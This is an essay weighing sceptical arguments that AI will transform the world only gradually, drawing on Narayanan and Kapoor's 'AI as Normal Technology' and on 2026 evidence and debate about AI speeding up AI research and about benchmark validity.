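Some sceptics accept everything AI has done and still doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. The best-known statement of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society gradually and that people can remain in control of it. Even technologies as important as electricity and the internet were normal in this sense.

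Some sceptics mainly argue that a better model changes little by itself. Companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work, all of which takes time. Factories began to use electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big gains in productivity came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, banks and airlines have further reason to move slowly because their mistakes can be expensive or deadly.

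Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from depending on it. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and AI spreads more easily than electric motors did because a firm can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. The argument about reorganisation is stronger, since a law firm may have the best model on the day it comes out and still need years to decide who checks its work and who is liable when it is wrong.

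Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts the combined view that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He thinks the best objections to this view show at most that these changes will happen more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect, but still in the same direction.

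One of his reasons is that enthusiasts predict the largest and fastest change in human history, and predictions like that are nearly always wrong, so we should start by giving them a low probability. This is sensible, but evidence can raise a low probability. Someone who starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false should move to about 17%. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore agree on the starting probability and still disagree about how much the results of 2026 should change it.

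### Whether AI research is a special case

The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can speed up its own development without spreading through the whole economy. Only a handful of companies need to use it, and they are already eager to.

There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, as METR discloses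 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Sceptics answer that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need computers, which AI can't produce at will. Suppose AI can speed up every part of research except the experiments. If experiments originally took 50% of the time, research could become at most twice as fast, even if everything else took no time. If they took 20%, it could become at most five times as fast.

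Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he has seen economists endorse. It doesn't rule out that a shortage of computing power will slow research later, which he thinks was always the more plausible view. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Even the first step depends on how much of the doubling came from AI's own work. If AI contributed only a little over half, the speed-up from AI alone would be closer to 1.5 times.

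Another objection is that benchmarks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. By Naam's calculation, the benchmark trend implies that the best models of 1 September 2026 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The equivalent figure is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's estimate for its own research work and about 9 minutes in Google's, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compares the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 and 41 times.

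Naam's numbers are a strong reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast about employees. They also depend on how many tasks are impossible, an objection he addresses himself. People at work ask for things that can't be done or that they haven't explained properly. If 15% of requests are like that, AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, it can't reach 80% at all. A human engineer would have the same problem, so the most useful comparison would be with people given the same requests. The slow growth Naam found between June and October is harder to dismiss, although a few months is a short time to judge a trend.

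METR's own results also suggest that judgement is lagging behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This is much harder for a skill like choosing research topics, because nobody will know for years whether a choice was good.

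This argument may be the best current one for slower progress, and it explains why the same models can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and fail to design a useful test. But it describes a weakness of models in late 2026, and later models may not share it. In 2022 forecasters had similar reasons to doubt that AI would soon win an olympiad gold medal, and they underestimated its chances. Sceptics would have a stronger case if they said which tasks requiring judgement AI would still fail at, and until when.

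In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides expected AI to reach the limits of most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might keep failing at some mundane tasks. They also agreed that a much stronger form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future.

Williams accepts that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right. He thinks governments and societies should give this possibility a lot of weight in their decisions.
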